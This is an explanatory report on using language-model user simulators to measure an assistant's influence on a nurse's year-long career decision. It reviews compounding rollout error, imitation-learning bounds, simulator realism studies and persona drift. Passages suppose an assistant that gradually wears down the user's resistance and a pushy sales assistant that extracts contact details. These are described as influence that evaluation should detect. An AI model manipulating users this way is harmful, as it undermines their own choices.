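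Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared relatives' predictions of patients' choices with those of a rule that uses no personal information. The rule, based on what most Americans say they want, predicts that a patient would accept life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the same scenarios, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. The relatives' personal knowledge therefore gave them no overall advantage, although they may still have had some, since they and the rule may have been right about different patients.

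*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a paper about strokes, shows how high agreement can hide this problem. In one scenario, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and their surrogates predicted their choices. The predictions were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients chose the drug and 97.5% of surrogates predicted it, so random pairs of patients and surrogates would have agreed about 95% of the time. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.18 in this scenario and −0.02 in another.

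Software can now do at least as well as relatives on some of these questions. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether someone would want resuscitation. Its three models were right up to 70.6% of the time, and all of them, including one that used only demographic data, did better than the participants' partners. We shouldn't expect any predictor to get close to 100%, because patients' preferences can shift. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

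Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to train a language model on material by or about the individual patient. They cite the interview-based twins as about 85% accurate, but that figure is the twins' agreement with people's answers divided by those people's agreement with their own answers when retested. The newest prompted twin matches its person's answers only 72.8% of the time.

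Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who has already lost capacity. The patient can't answer, and may die. Even if the patient recovers, the illness may have changed them, so their answer might differ from the one they would have given before. They therefore recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing capacity.

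A developer could test Mara's simulator in the same way, using answers she gave before she started using the assistant. After that, the developer can only check the simulator against new answers that the assistant may have influenced.

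## How does prediction error grow from turn to turn?

To simulate Mara for a year, the simulator has to build on its own predictions. It predicts something she would say, adds it to the record as if she had said it, and makes the next prediction from the longer record. The resulting sequence is called a *rollout*. *Compounding error* is error that grows over a rollout because later predictions build on earlier mistakes.

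### One wrong message

Suppose the developer has chosen the replacement baseline, so the simulated Mara spends the year with a plain assistant that stays out of her decision. In each turn, the simulator reads the record and writes Mara's message, and the plain assistant replies. Both messages then become part of the record that the simulator reads in the next turn.

After a bad shift in March, the uninfluenced Mara would have written that she can't stand her ward. The simulator writes that she can't stand nursing. This is nearly right, and a test of single answers might score it highly. But the plain assistant replies to the message it receives, so it lists jobs that former nurses take instead of explaining how to transfer to another ward. The simulator then predicts that Mara responds to the list by asking what retraining costs, which may be exactly what she would ask if she saw it. The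 simulator has made only one mistake, but every later message depends on it, and by the tenth turn the record contains a budget and half a plan for a shop.

A model's mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in one experiment had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier conversation, the models made more errors later on. Models that reason step by step before answering didn't have this problem. That is encouraging, but a model can recalculate a sum from the words,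 and it couldn't learn from Mara's record that she was only tired of her ward.

### Three ways for error to grow

Let e(t) be the error after t steps, meaning the distance between the simulated Mara and the uninfluenced one. We could measure it on a scale from 0, where she is certain to stay in nursing, to 1, where she is certain to leave. Each step multiplies the existing error by K and adds a new error ε (epsilon), which the simulator would make even if everything before it were correct:

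e(t+1) = K × e(t) + ε

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses this recursion to derive an upper limit on a learned model's error. If two versions of Mara start a step a distance d apart, they end it at most K × d apart. If the model starts with no error, its error after n steps is at most ε × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). The actual error can be smaller, but it reaches this limit in some simple deterministic systems.

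With ε = 0.01, small differences in K matter a great deal:

| K | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.09 | 26.10 |

When K is 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the existing error and adds 0.01, so the error levels off at 0.1, where the two amounts are equal. When K is 1, each step adds 0.01 and removes nothing. When K is 1.05, each step adds 0.01 and also increases the existing error by 5%. The scale ends at 1, so an error of 26 is impossible, and the limit is no use to the developer once it passes 1, at step 37.

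The three cases look similar after ten steps, so they would be hard to tell apart in a short test. A better simulator also affects them differently. Halving ε halves the final error when K is 0.9. When K is 1, it doubles the time the error takes to reach 1, from 100 steps to 200. When K is 1.05, it extends that time only from 37 steps to 50.

K is below 1 when something pulls a person back to where they would have been anyway. The simulator might make Mara too gloomy on Tuesday, but her usual temperament, a friend's visit and a good shift may bring her back by Friday. K is above 1 when a small difference leads to choices that close off others. A slightly gloomier Mara tells her manager she is thinking of leaving, the manager gives the training place to someone else, and Mara then has less reason to stay.

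K can change during the year. Suppose it is 0.9 in ordinary weeks, so the error has settled at 0.1, and then Mara has to accept or refuse a lease. If K is 5 that week, the error jumps to 0.51. It may not shrink again, because the habits that correct her mood don't undo a decision about a lease.

In Asadi and colleagues' result, K can be the value for the real system or for the model, whichever is smaller. A developer could keep K low by building a simulator that always returns to Mara's old views, but the result also requires the simulator to be within ε of her after one step from any situation, including ones where the real Mara would not go back.

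Experiments with physical systems show the same pattern. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks to predict simple mathematical systems and simulated robots. In stable systems the error soon levelled off, while in truly unstable ones it grew too fast to plot. The system's behavior affected the error more than the model's design did. If this carries over to people, a better simulator may help less than choosing a part of Mara's life that tends to correct itself.

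Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, also found that error levelled off, this time in language models, some of which played users. They measured how far each model's word probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's over conversations of up to about ten turns. But at each turn GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the other model, including that model's earlier mistakes. So their measure is closer to ε, the new error at each step, than to the distance from the conversation a real person would have had.

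### Leaving the path and coming back

In a simpler model, a rollout at each turn is either on the path the uninfluenced Mara would have taken or off it. If a rollout has a 1% chance of leaving the path at each turn and can never return, 90% of rollouts are still on the path after 10 turns (0.99¹⁰), 37% after 100, and 5% after 300 (one turn for each of Mara's conversations).

Now suppose a rollout on the path still has a 1% chance of leaving it at each turn, but a rollout off the path has a 9% chance of returning, perhaps because the simulated Mara drops the shop idea and asks about other wards. If x is the share of rollouts off the path at one turn, the share at the next turn is 0.91x + 0.01(1 − x), or 0.9x + 0.01. This is the same recursion as before with K = 0.9, so in the long run about 10% of rollouts are off the path at any moment.

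If a rollout can't return to the path after leaving it, even a small gain in accuracy is valuable. Sinha and colleagues use a formula that predicts half of the rollouts will have left the path after 69 turns if the simulator has a 99% chance of staying on it each turn, and after 693 turns if that chance is 99.9%. The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake never changes, but their experiment shows that it can.

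### Copying a driver

Robotics researchers encountered this problem in *imitation learning*, which trains a model to copy someone's choices using a record of them. They call that person the *expert*, whether or not the choices are good. For example, a model learns to steer from recordings of a driver who stays in the middle of the lane. When the model drives, it drifts slightly toward the edge. The recordings contain no examples of driving there, so the model steers badly and drifts further.

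Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a model imitating an expert makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations the expert would also have been in. Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most about Tε. That mistake can take the model into an unfamiliar situation and lead to mistakes at every remaining step, at most T of them. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as about T²ε. With ε = 0.001, this is 0.1 mistakes over 10 steps and 10 mistakes over 100 steps, a hundredfold increase for a task ten times longer.

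Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a fix called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Record the expert and train a first model on the recordings.
2. Let the model drive, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
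4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new model, and repeat from step 2.

The model therefore learns what to do at the edge of the road, because it has been there and the expert has given it the right answer. The limit on extra mistakes falls from about T²ε to about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches. Here u is the largest number of extra mistakes that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the expert can get back on course within a few steps. In the worst case u grows with T, and DAgger's limit is then no better than the original one.

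### Nobody to ask

DAgger would be ideal for Mara's simulator, except that step 3 is impossible. Suppose a rollout reaches a conversation in April about the cost of retraining. As the expert, the developer needs Mara as she would be after those months with the plain assistant, and that person doesn't exist. The real Mara has spent the same months with the assistant under test. She could read the simulated conversation and reply, but her reply would reflect that assistant's influence. Training on many such replies would make the simulator more like the person it was supposed to replace as judge.

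A driver can answer the question in step 3 without having left the road, because a picture of the road's edge contains everything they need to say "steer left". But a transcript leaves out things that would affect Mara's reply, such as what the intervening months would have done to her mood, plans and friendships.

There are two partial substitutes. Before her first conversation, the real Mara and the uninfluenced Mara are the same person, so the developer could describe an imagined April to her and ask what she would say, but she would be guessing about her future self. The developer could also ask nurses who are actually in their fourth month of using the plain assistant. The simulator could learn from their answers how nurses tend to react, but digital twins already capture group averages better than they capture individuals.

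*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can help to question an expert instead of relying only on recordings. In its setting, noise sometimes replaces the expert's choices, and the learner must perform as well as the expert would without the noise. If the learner has only recordings, the number it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. When noise replaces one choice in ten, adding 100 steps can multiply that number by about 38,000. If the learner can question the noisy expert in the situations the learner reaches, the number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of the horizon. Mara's records are noisy in this sense if the developer wants her settled judgment rather than what she happened to write after a night shift.

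Recordings may also not be enough when a system is unstable, meaning that small differences can grow by themselves. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when the actions in such a system are continuous, such as a steering angle, no method that learns only from recordings can always avoid error that grows exponentially. Error in copying separate symbols, such as words, grows at most like a power of the horizon. Mara's messages consist of words, but her savings and exhaustion are continuous.

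Shorter rollouts also help when they start from real situations. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which studies reinforcement learning with a learned model of the environment, one term in the error bound is proportional to the length of each rollout. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests simulating only a few turns after the real opening of a conversation. But any real opening taken after Mara's first exchange already contains the assistant's influence, so this method keeps the simulator close to the influenced Mara rather than the uninfluenced one it is supposed to predict.

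### When a longer horizon does no harm

Error doesn't always grow with the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a model can learn from recordings alone with an error that doesn't depend on the horizon. They also trained models to copy experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and the models did no worse over longer runs.

This doesn't contradict the T²ε limit, which takes the error per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead prove a limit on the error over the whole path. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, this limits the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere on the path. The limit depends on the number of complete recorded paths and the range of models that training can choose from, but not on the length of the paths. The error per step must therefore be smaller on longer paths.

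The result requires training with *log loss*, which penalizes a model more heavily the less probable it made what the expert actually did. The model must also use the same parameters at every step, or at least its complexity must not grow with the horizon. Language models normally meet both conditions. The third condition is that the total score for a path stays within a fixed range however long the path is, which it does if the developer scores only Mara's final verdict.

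The other conditions are harder to meet. The error shrinks with more recordings of complete paths, but the developer has no recording of Mara's year without the assistant and can't collect several. Her earlier years might help, though in some of them she wasn't deciding whether to open a shop. People also don't always react the same way. If an expert acts somewhat randomly, halving the error can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If every step can add to the score, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the horizon.

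Finally, one of the models that training can choose from must match the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when none does, ordinary next-word training can end up with an error larger than the best available model's by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The same is true of any training method that just adds up a penalty for each step. Another method avoids this but takes too much computation to be practical.

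*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient method for a simple family of models that reduces this factor to roughly the square root of the sequence length. For 10,000 steps, the factor is about 100 instead of 10,000. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method that must choose a model from the family can do fundamentally better in general.

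One of their examples, restated here with yes-or-no answers, shows why more data doesn't help. In 99 out of 100 conversations, a person gives 100 answers at random, half of them yes. In the remaining conversation, they say yes every time. The model has one adjustable setting, from 0 to 1, for both kinds of conversation. At 0 it predicts the ordinary conversations perfectly and gets only the rare one wrong. But log loss is lowest at 1, because the rare conversation adds a penalty for each of its 100 answers. The model then predicts about 52.5 yeses in an ordinary conversation instead of 50, even with unlimited data.

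A simulator of Mara almost certainly fails to match her exactly, because she acts on things she never wrote down. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested a similar mismatch in simulated robots, giving the copy less information than the expert. The copy's error depended strongly on the horizon when it learned from recordings, and less strongly when it learned with DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks without the mismatch, so the paper suggests that the mismatch causes more of the growth in error than a shortage of data does.

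### Bias and honest spread

Two rollouts of the same simulator can end differently without either being wrong. If Mara's year really could have gone several ways, a good simulator should produce all of them in the right proportions. Bias differs from this legitimate spread because it pushes the rollouts away from the true proportions.

Suppose Mara's wish to leave nursing goes up or down by one point each week, at random. After 100 weeks, the typical distance from where she started is 10 points (the square root of 100). A perfect simulator would show this spread too, and any single rollout could be far from what would have happened. Suppose a second simulator also adds 0.1 points every week. After 4 weeks the bias is 0.4 points against a typical random change of 2, so hardly anyone would notice it. After 100 weeks both are 10 points, and after 400 weeks the bias is 40 points while the random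 change is 20. Averaging thousands of rollouts would remove the randomness but not the bias.

The digital twins' biases toward generic answers and in favor of technology could build up from turn to turn. A small bias might not matter in one answer, but the simulator could repeat it in every message for a year.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way developers train a simulator can also introduce bias. Some simulators learn from old conversations that someone labeled after reading them to the end. Suppose 80% of customers would buy one product if it were recommended, 20% would buy another, and the old assistant recommended each half the time. The simulator learns that 50% of conversations end in a purchase. If a new assistant always recommends the first product, 80% of real customers would buy it, but only 50% of simulated customers would,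 because the label fixes the outcome before the simulated conversation begins.

This mismatch multiplies from turn to turn. Tennenholtz and colleagues divide the probability of each simulated message by its true probability, then multiply these ratios over the conversation. If the ratio's variance is at least some fixed amount at each turn, the variance of the product grows geometrically. With a variance of 0.05 per turn, it is at least 0.63 after 10 turns and about 130 after 100. If the developer reweighted rollouts to correct the mismatch, a few of them could then dominate the result. One of the remedies Tennenholtz and colleagues propose is to use only facts from before the conversation. For Mara, the developer could use her savings and temperament as they were in the first week, but not a label such as "eventually left nursing", because the assistant may have helped make that true.

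### Wrong words and wrong verdicts

A rollout can get most of Mara's words wrong and still reach the right verdict. The simulated Mara might confide in a colleague when the uninfluenced one would have called her sister, and both might decide to stay. In the two-state example without returns, 63% of rollouts are off the path after 100 turns. If four out of five of those still reach the right verdict, only about 13% of all rollouts get it wrong.

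A prediction error is more likely to change the verdict when the decision is close. Suppose Mara leaves if her wish to do so is above 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. When K is 0.9, the error levels off at 0.1, which is too small to reverse the decision if the uninfluenced Mara would be at 0.9 but large enough if she would be at 0.55. Simulation is therefore least reliable for people who are nearly undecided, who may also be the easiest for an assistant to sway.

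Each verdict depends on the path, so a simulator that produces complete paths in nearly the right proportions will also produce verdicts in nearly the right proportions. Predicting each message well in isolation doesn't guarantee this. Yet *TRACER* (2026), which trains simulators on whole conversations, notes that earlier methods mostly train them to get individual responses or next actions right.

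AI assistants show a similar gap. *TurnFlow* (2026) tested nine language models in 490 scenarios where a simulated user revealed requirements over several turns. The models could be helpful at each turn and still fail to combine all the requirements in their final decision. Similarly, a simulator of Mara's year could write a believable message every day and then draw a conclusion from those messages that she wouldn't have drawn.

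## Do simulated users stay true to real people over long conversations?

Researchers can compare simulated users with real ones directly if the conversations are short. They give both the same task and the same assistant, then compare what each wrote and how the conversations ended. Developers test chatbots on simulated users because real testers are slow and expensive, and most of this work is done to find out whether the results carry over to people.

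### Customers who are too easy to serve

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play airline and shop customers. The tasks came from τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. Three people did each of the 165 tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent.

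The study scores simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their messages, their ratings of the agent, and the agent's success with them match those of real people. Human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer models may do better, but outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better simulators.

Most of the differences made the agent's job easier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, used polite phrases in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human participant typed a name and zip code, got an error, couldn't say which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full, helpful sentences and needed three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking.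 The human replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, while GPT-4o apologized and offered the agent something else to do.

The agent therefore succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, completing up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators compared with 63.6% with people. The simulated customers also gave higher ratings. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale, and its scores for how human the agent seemed were higher by 55%. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

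In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used 18 of the shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people each and the other had 22. Conversations lasted about 15 turns. Simulated customers were polite in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. The simulators also asked about twice as many questions, so they showed some signs of uncertainty, but they lacked the confusion that makes a task fail. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62% and 40% of the failures, respectively.

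In this study, simulated customers understated the agent's success rate on some tasks and overstated it on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of the first gap may be luck, because each task had only five simulated runs. The average gap across difficulty levels was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer therefore can't correct the simulated results by subtracting a constant, and might not know how large the error is for someone like Mara.

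The participants in both studies were playing a role, and people pretending to want a refund may be calmer than people who want one. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, avoided this by starting from about 1,000 logged conversations between real users and chatbots, which averaged seven turns and covered 16 subjects, including job applications and mental health. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with a chatbot, and the researchers stopped them after ten turns.

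Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on prompting wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users generally gave more praise, expressed more joy and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. The seventh simulator, UserLM, came closer to real users on most measures, though it wrote only 90 words. It had an advantage because its developers had trained it on real users' messages, including some from one of the collections used to build the test.

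### Does describing the user help?

A developer would know a lot about Mara and could give the simulator that information. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence that this can work. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with one of nine assistants on a math problem or a piece of writing. The conversations averaged seven to eight turns and took more than 20 minutes. In the math conversations, people wrote about 16 words per message, while a simulator without a profile wrote about 90. When the researchers added a profile of how the user behaves in conversation, the simulator's messages fell to 24 words.

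Profiles also made the simulated conversations more useful for comparing assistants. The correlation between assistants' ratings in simulated and real conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for math and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. These correlations are between averages over groups of conversations, so they don't show that the simulator matched individual users. The researchers also drew each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then had to imitate, and no such conversation exists for the uninfluenced Mara.

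General instructions to act more like a human have worked less well. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, hesitate, push back and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But it now sounded uncertain twice as often as people did, it expressed less emotion than before, and its overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Liu and colleagues found that when they gave a simulator a persona suited to the task, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic, what it disclosed about itself became less like what real users disclose. Seshadri and colleagues asked their simulator to be less polite, which reduced its error for some groups and increased it for others.

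### What an agreeable simulator would miss

Suppose the assistant under test gradually wears down Mara's resistance. In March she says she could never leave her patients. The assistant accepts this, mentions a happy shopkeeper two weeks later, and keeps returning to the subject until she says "maybe" in June. A simulated Mara who is too agreeable would say "maybe" in March. A developer who tested assistants on this simulation would get the same result from a patient persuader and a blunt one, and would have no reason to look for gradual persuasion.

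An agreeable simulator is even more harmful when it produces the no-influence baseline. If the simulated Mara goes along with anything the plain assistant, her sister or her colleagues mention, she may end up in a shop too, and the assistant under test will seem to have had no effect.

*TRACER* shows how large this error can be. It uses real customer-service chats of 3 to 15 turns and measures whether the customer left contact details. In the test set, 51.24% of real customers did. When general-purpose models played the same customers, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 79.7% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. A simulator's politeness is therefore a poor guide to how easily it gives in.

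Suppose a pushy sales assistant gets details from 60% of customers, and a plain one would have got them from 51%, so the pushy assistant's real effect is 9 percentage points. If Claude 4.5 Sonnet simulated the plain assistant's customers, the effect would appear to be 54 points. If Doubao simulated them, it would appear to be minus 20 points, wrongly suggesting that the pushy assistant had put people off.

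### Losing the character

As a conversation gets longer, a simulator can also stop resembling the person its developer described, which researchers call *persona drift*. One suspected cause is that the description becomes a smaller share of the text the model reads. Another is that training has made models more likely to give agreeable replies, even when the person they are simulating isn't agreeable.

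Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured this in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. One of four language models played a student with ADHD who was telling a friend, played by another model, about a day at school. After every four messages, a panel of models rated how strongly the student's symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. Some of the students received one of several kinds of help:

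| Help during the conversation | First rating | Last rating | Slowing of the later decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A short reminder to stay in character | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The full description again | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| An instruction about specific behaviors | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The simulator received the reminder and the full description three times, on a fixed schedule. Sending them only when the ratings had moved too far worked no better overall. For the specific instructions, another model compared the student's recent behavior with the first rating and wrote a correction, such as telling the simulator to show more restlessness. This worked best, though no method stopped the drift. The corrections used the same 18 questions as the ratings, so the simulator may partly have learned to satisfy the questionnaire.

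Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments suggesting that developers would not catch drift by interviewing the simulator from time to time. When asked directly, models kept giving answers that fit the persona, even as their behavior in open conversation moved away from it.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the drift through training. According to Leins and colleagues, Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning over whole conversations in 2025 to reward the model for staying consistent with its persona, and inconsistency fell by more than 55%.

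### A Mara who never changes

Leins and colleagues warn that "stability is not validity". Their methods hold the simulated student to its own first few messages, so if those messages were a caricature, the methods preserve it. The study included no real students, so it can't show how much a real student's visible symptoms would vary over the same conversation.

Real people also change over a year. If the developer repeats January's description of Mara to the simulator before every message, the simulated Mara will still have January's worries in October. A developer who chose natural-shifts reward, so that Mara could change as she would have without the AI, would then get something close to initial reward, in which she stays the same. Corrections aimed at specific behaviors could be worse. If the simulated Mara cheered up because she had moved to a better ward, the monitoring model would detect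 a departure from the first rating and instruct the simulator to make her tired again.

The developer could update the description during the year, but the updates would have to come from the simulator's own account of the year, including its mistakes.

A better target is for simulated users to change as real people do, which is roughly what *TRACER* aims for. A language model labels how willing each real customer seemed at each turn. The simulator first learns to imitate the real chats, then practices with a fixed assistant. It gets a reward for ending at the same level of willingness as the real customer and for rising and falling in a similar order, though not necessarily at the same pace. The reward is lower if the simulated customer's willingness barely changes.

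After this training, 50.5% of simulated customers left their details, close to the 51.24% of real customers who did. The simulator got the individual outcome right in 79.2% of chats, compared with between 50% and 59% for general-purpose models. People who saw a real chat next to a simulated one picked out the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. However, within groups of similar customers of the same merchant, the simulated rate differed from the real rate by an average of about 16 percentage points.

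This method learned from 8,040 real chats. Doing the same for Mara would require thousands of records of people who spent a year with the plain assistant, with their changes of mind labeled. A company willing to wait could collect these, but they would be a better guide to people in general than to Mara.

### Starting from a model that isn't an assistant

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, blame many of these faults on using assistants to play users. A *base model* is a language model trained only to continue text, before any training as an assistant. It has learned from huge numbers of writers, so it can continue a conversation as many different people might. Assistant training then gives it one consistent, helpful voice, but a simulator needs to sound like many different users.

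Kang and colleagues compared seven open models before and after assistant training by having each write a user's next message. On a scale where 1 means a set of messages is indistinguishable from human ones, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of conversations, and the assistant versions scored substantially lower. In a travel-planning task where each user had a private list of wishes, people and base models expressed about one wish per message, while the assistant versions expressed between 2.8 and 6.6. When the travel agent first asked how the user was, one assistant version, writing as the user, replied by requesting outdoor seating.

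Base models sometimes wander off the subject, and Kang and colleagues say they may also lose track of a person's inner state over long contexts. The researchers' remedy is a *tandem model*, in which a base model writes several possible messages and an assistant model picks one without editing it. This kept nearly all of the base model's variety and came closest to people in the order of moves in a conversation, such as asking for something and then giving details. But the models in these experiments wrote only the next message in an existing conversation, so the results don't show whether a tandem model would stay on course if it had to build on its own messages for weeks.

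UserLM, a base model further trained on real users' messages, did best in Liu and colleagues' comparison but scored only 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' study, well below the best general-purpose models. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent also succeeded less often with UserLM and the other specialized simulators than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because the simulators had difficulty following instructions for a complex role, not because they behaved more realistically. Mara's simulator would have to both sound natural and stay in its role, and so far the models that are good at one have tended to be worse at the other.

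### How long the tests lasted

| Study | Human comparison | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 451 people | One customer-service task |
| Seshadri and colleagues | About 340 people | About 15 turns |
| Liu and colleagues | About 1,000 logged conversations | 7 turns on average |
| Dou and colleagues | 107 people | 7 to 8 turns on average |
| *TRACER* | 3,866 logged chats | 3 to 15 turns |
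| Kang and colleagues | Five collections of conversations | The next message |
| Leins and colleagues | None | 28 messages |

All of these are single conversations. Mara's year has 3,000 messages, about a hundred times as many as the longest of them, spread over 300 occasions with night shifts, holidays and other people's advice in between. Dou and colleagues list repeated sessions as future work. Kang and colleagues point out that the conversations in models' training data are also mostly short. Diaries are one of the few sources that follow someone for months, and the group has started to explore simulated diary entries as a way to model change.

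No published study appears to have built a simulator of a named individual and checked it, over weeks or months, against what that person went on to say. The short tests can't be extrapolated to such periods either, because their results differ. Dongre and colleagues saw drift level off within about ten turns, while the simulated students who got no help, assessed with a different measure, were still losing their symptoms when their conversations ended at message 28.

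## How predictable are a person's conclusions after months or a life decision?

A simulator could write exactly as Mara does and still fail to predict that her hospital will close her ward in May. Social scientists have often tried to predict what will happen to people years ahead, using more data than a developer is likely to have about Mara. Their results give some idea of how much even an excellent simulator could predict.

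### A contest to predict six outcomes

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of American families who had a child in a large city around 2000. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, and visited the families' homes. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues turned this study into a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

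The 160 teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organizers had withheld.

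The contest scored predictions by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average every time. At 0.05, it was 2.5% smaller.

The organizers also tried a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from age nine. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many others. The teams used very different methods, but for every outcome, the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to what actually happened, so a better algorithm probably wouldn't have helped much with these data.

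These were six outcomes in one group of families, with a gap of six years. Mara's simulator only has to cover one year, and she is an adult with a job. But it has to predict what she would think, which is harder to determine than whether she was evicted.

### Error that more data can and can't remove

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were so poor (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They also divided prediction error into two parts. *Irreducible error* comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. *Learning error* is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. If we square the errors and average them, the two parts add up to the total.

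Suppose 100 nurses look exactly like Mara in the simulator's January data, and by December 60 of them would be glad to leave nursing. The best possible forecast for Mara is 60%. If the simulator predicts 75%, its learning error is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the irreducible error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Unlimited records of other nurses could eliminate the learning error, but that would reduce the total by less than 9%. If the simulator had to answer yes or no for each nurse, it would still be wrong about 40 of the 100.

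The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. One is events after data collection ends. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood, but her father then died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Small events can matter too. Charles attended an online school and usually did well, but in the one term that counted he was working in the basement, where he played video games. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

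The other two sources are things the researchers could have measured but didn't, and things they measured too coarsely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor got her ready for school and her grandparents took her in. Hennessey told the survey she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which didn't convey that they physically fought.

Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more combinations to learn. Even if each of the 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no question, there would be far more possible sets of answers than people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the horizon is very short, such as a day, or when an earlier measurement of the outcome predicts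 the later one well. The restaurant recommendation meets both conditions, while Mara's year meets neither.

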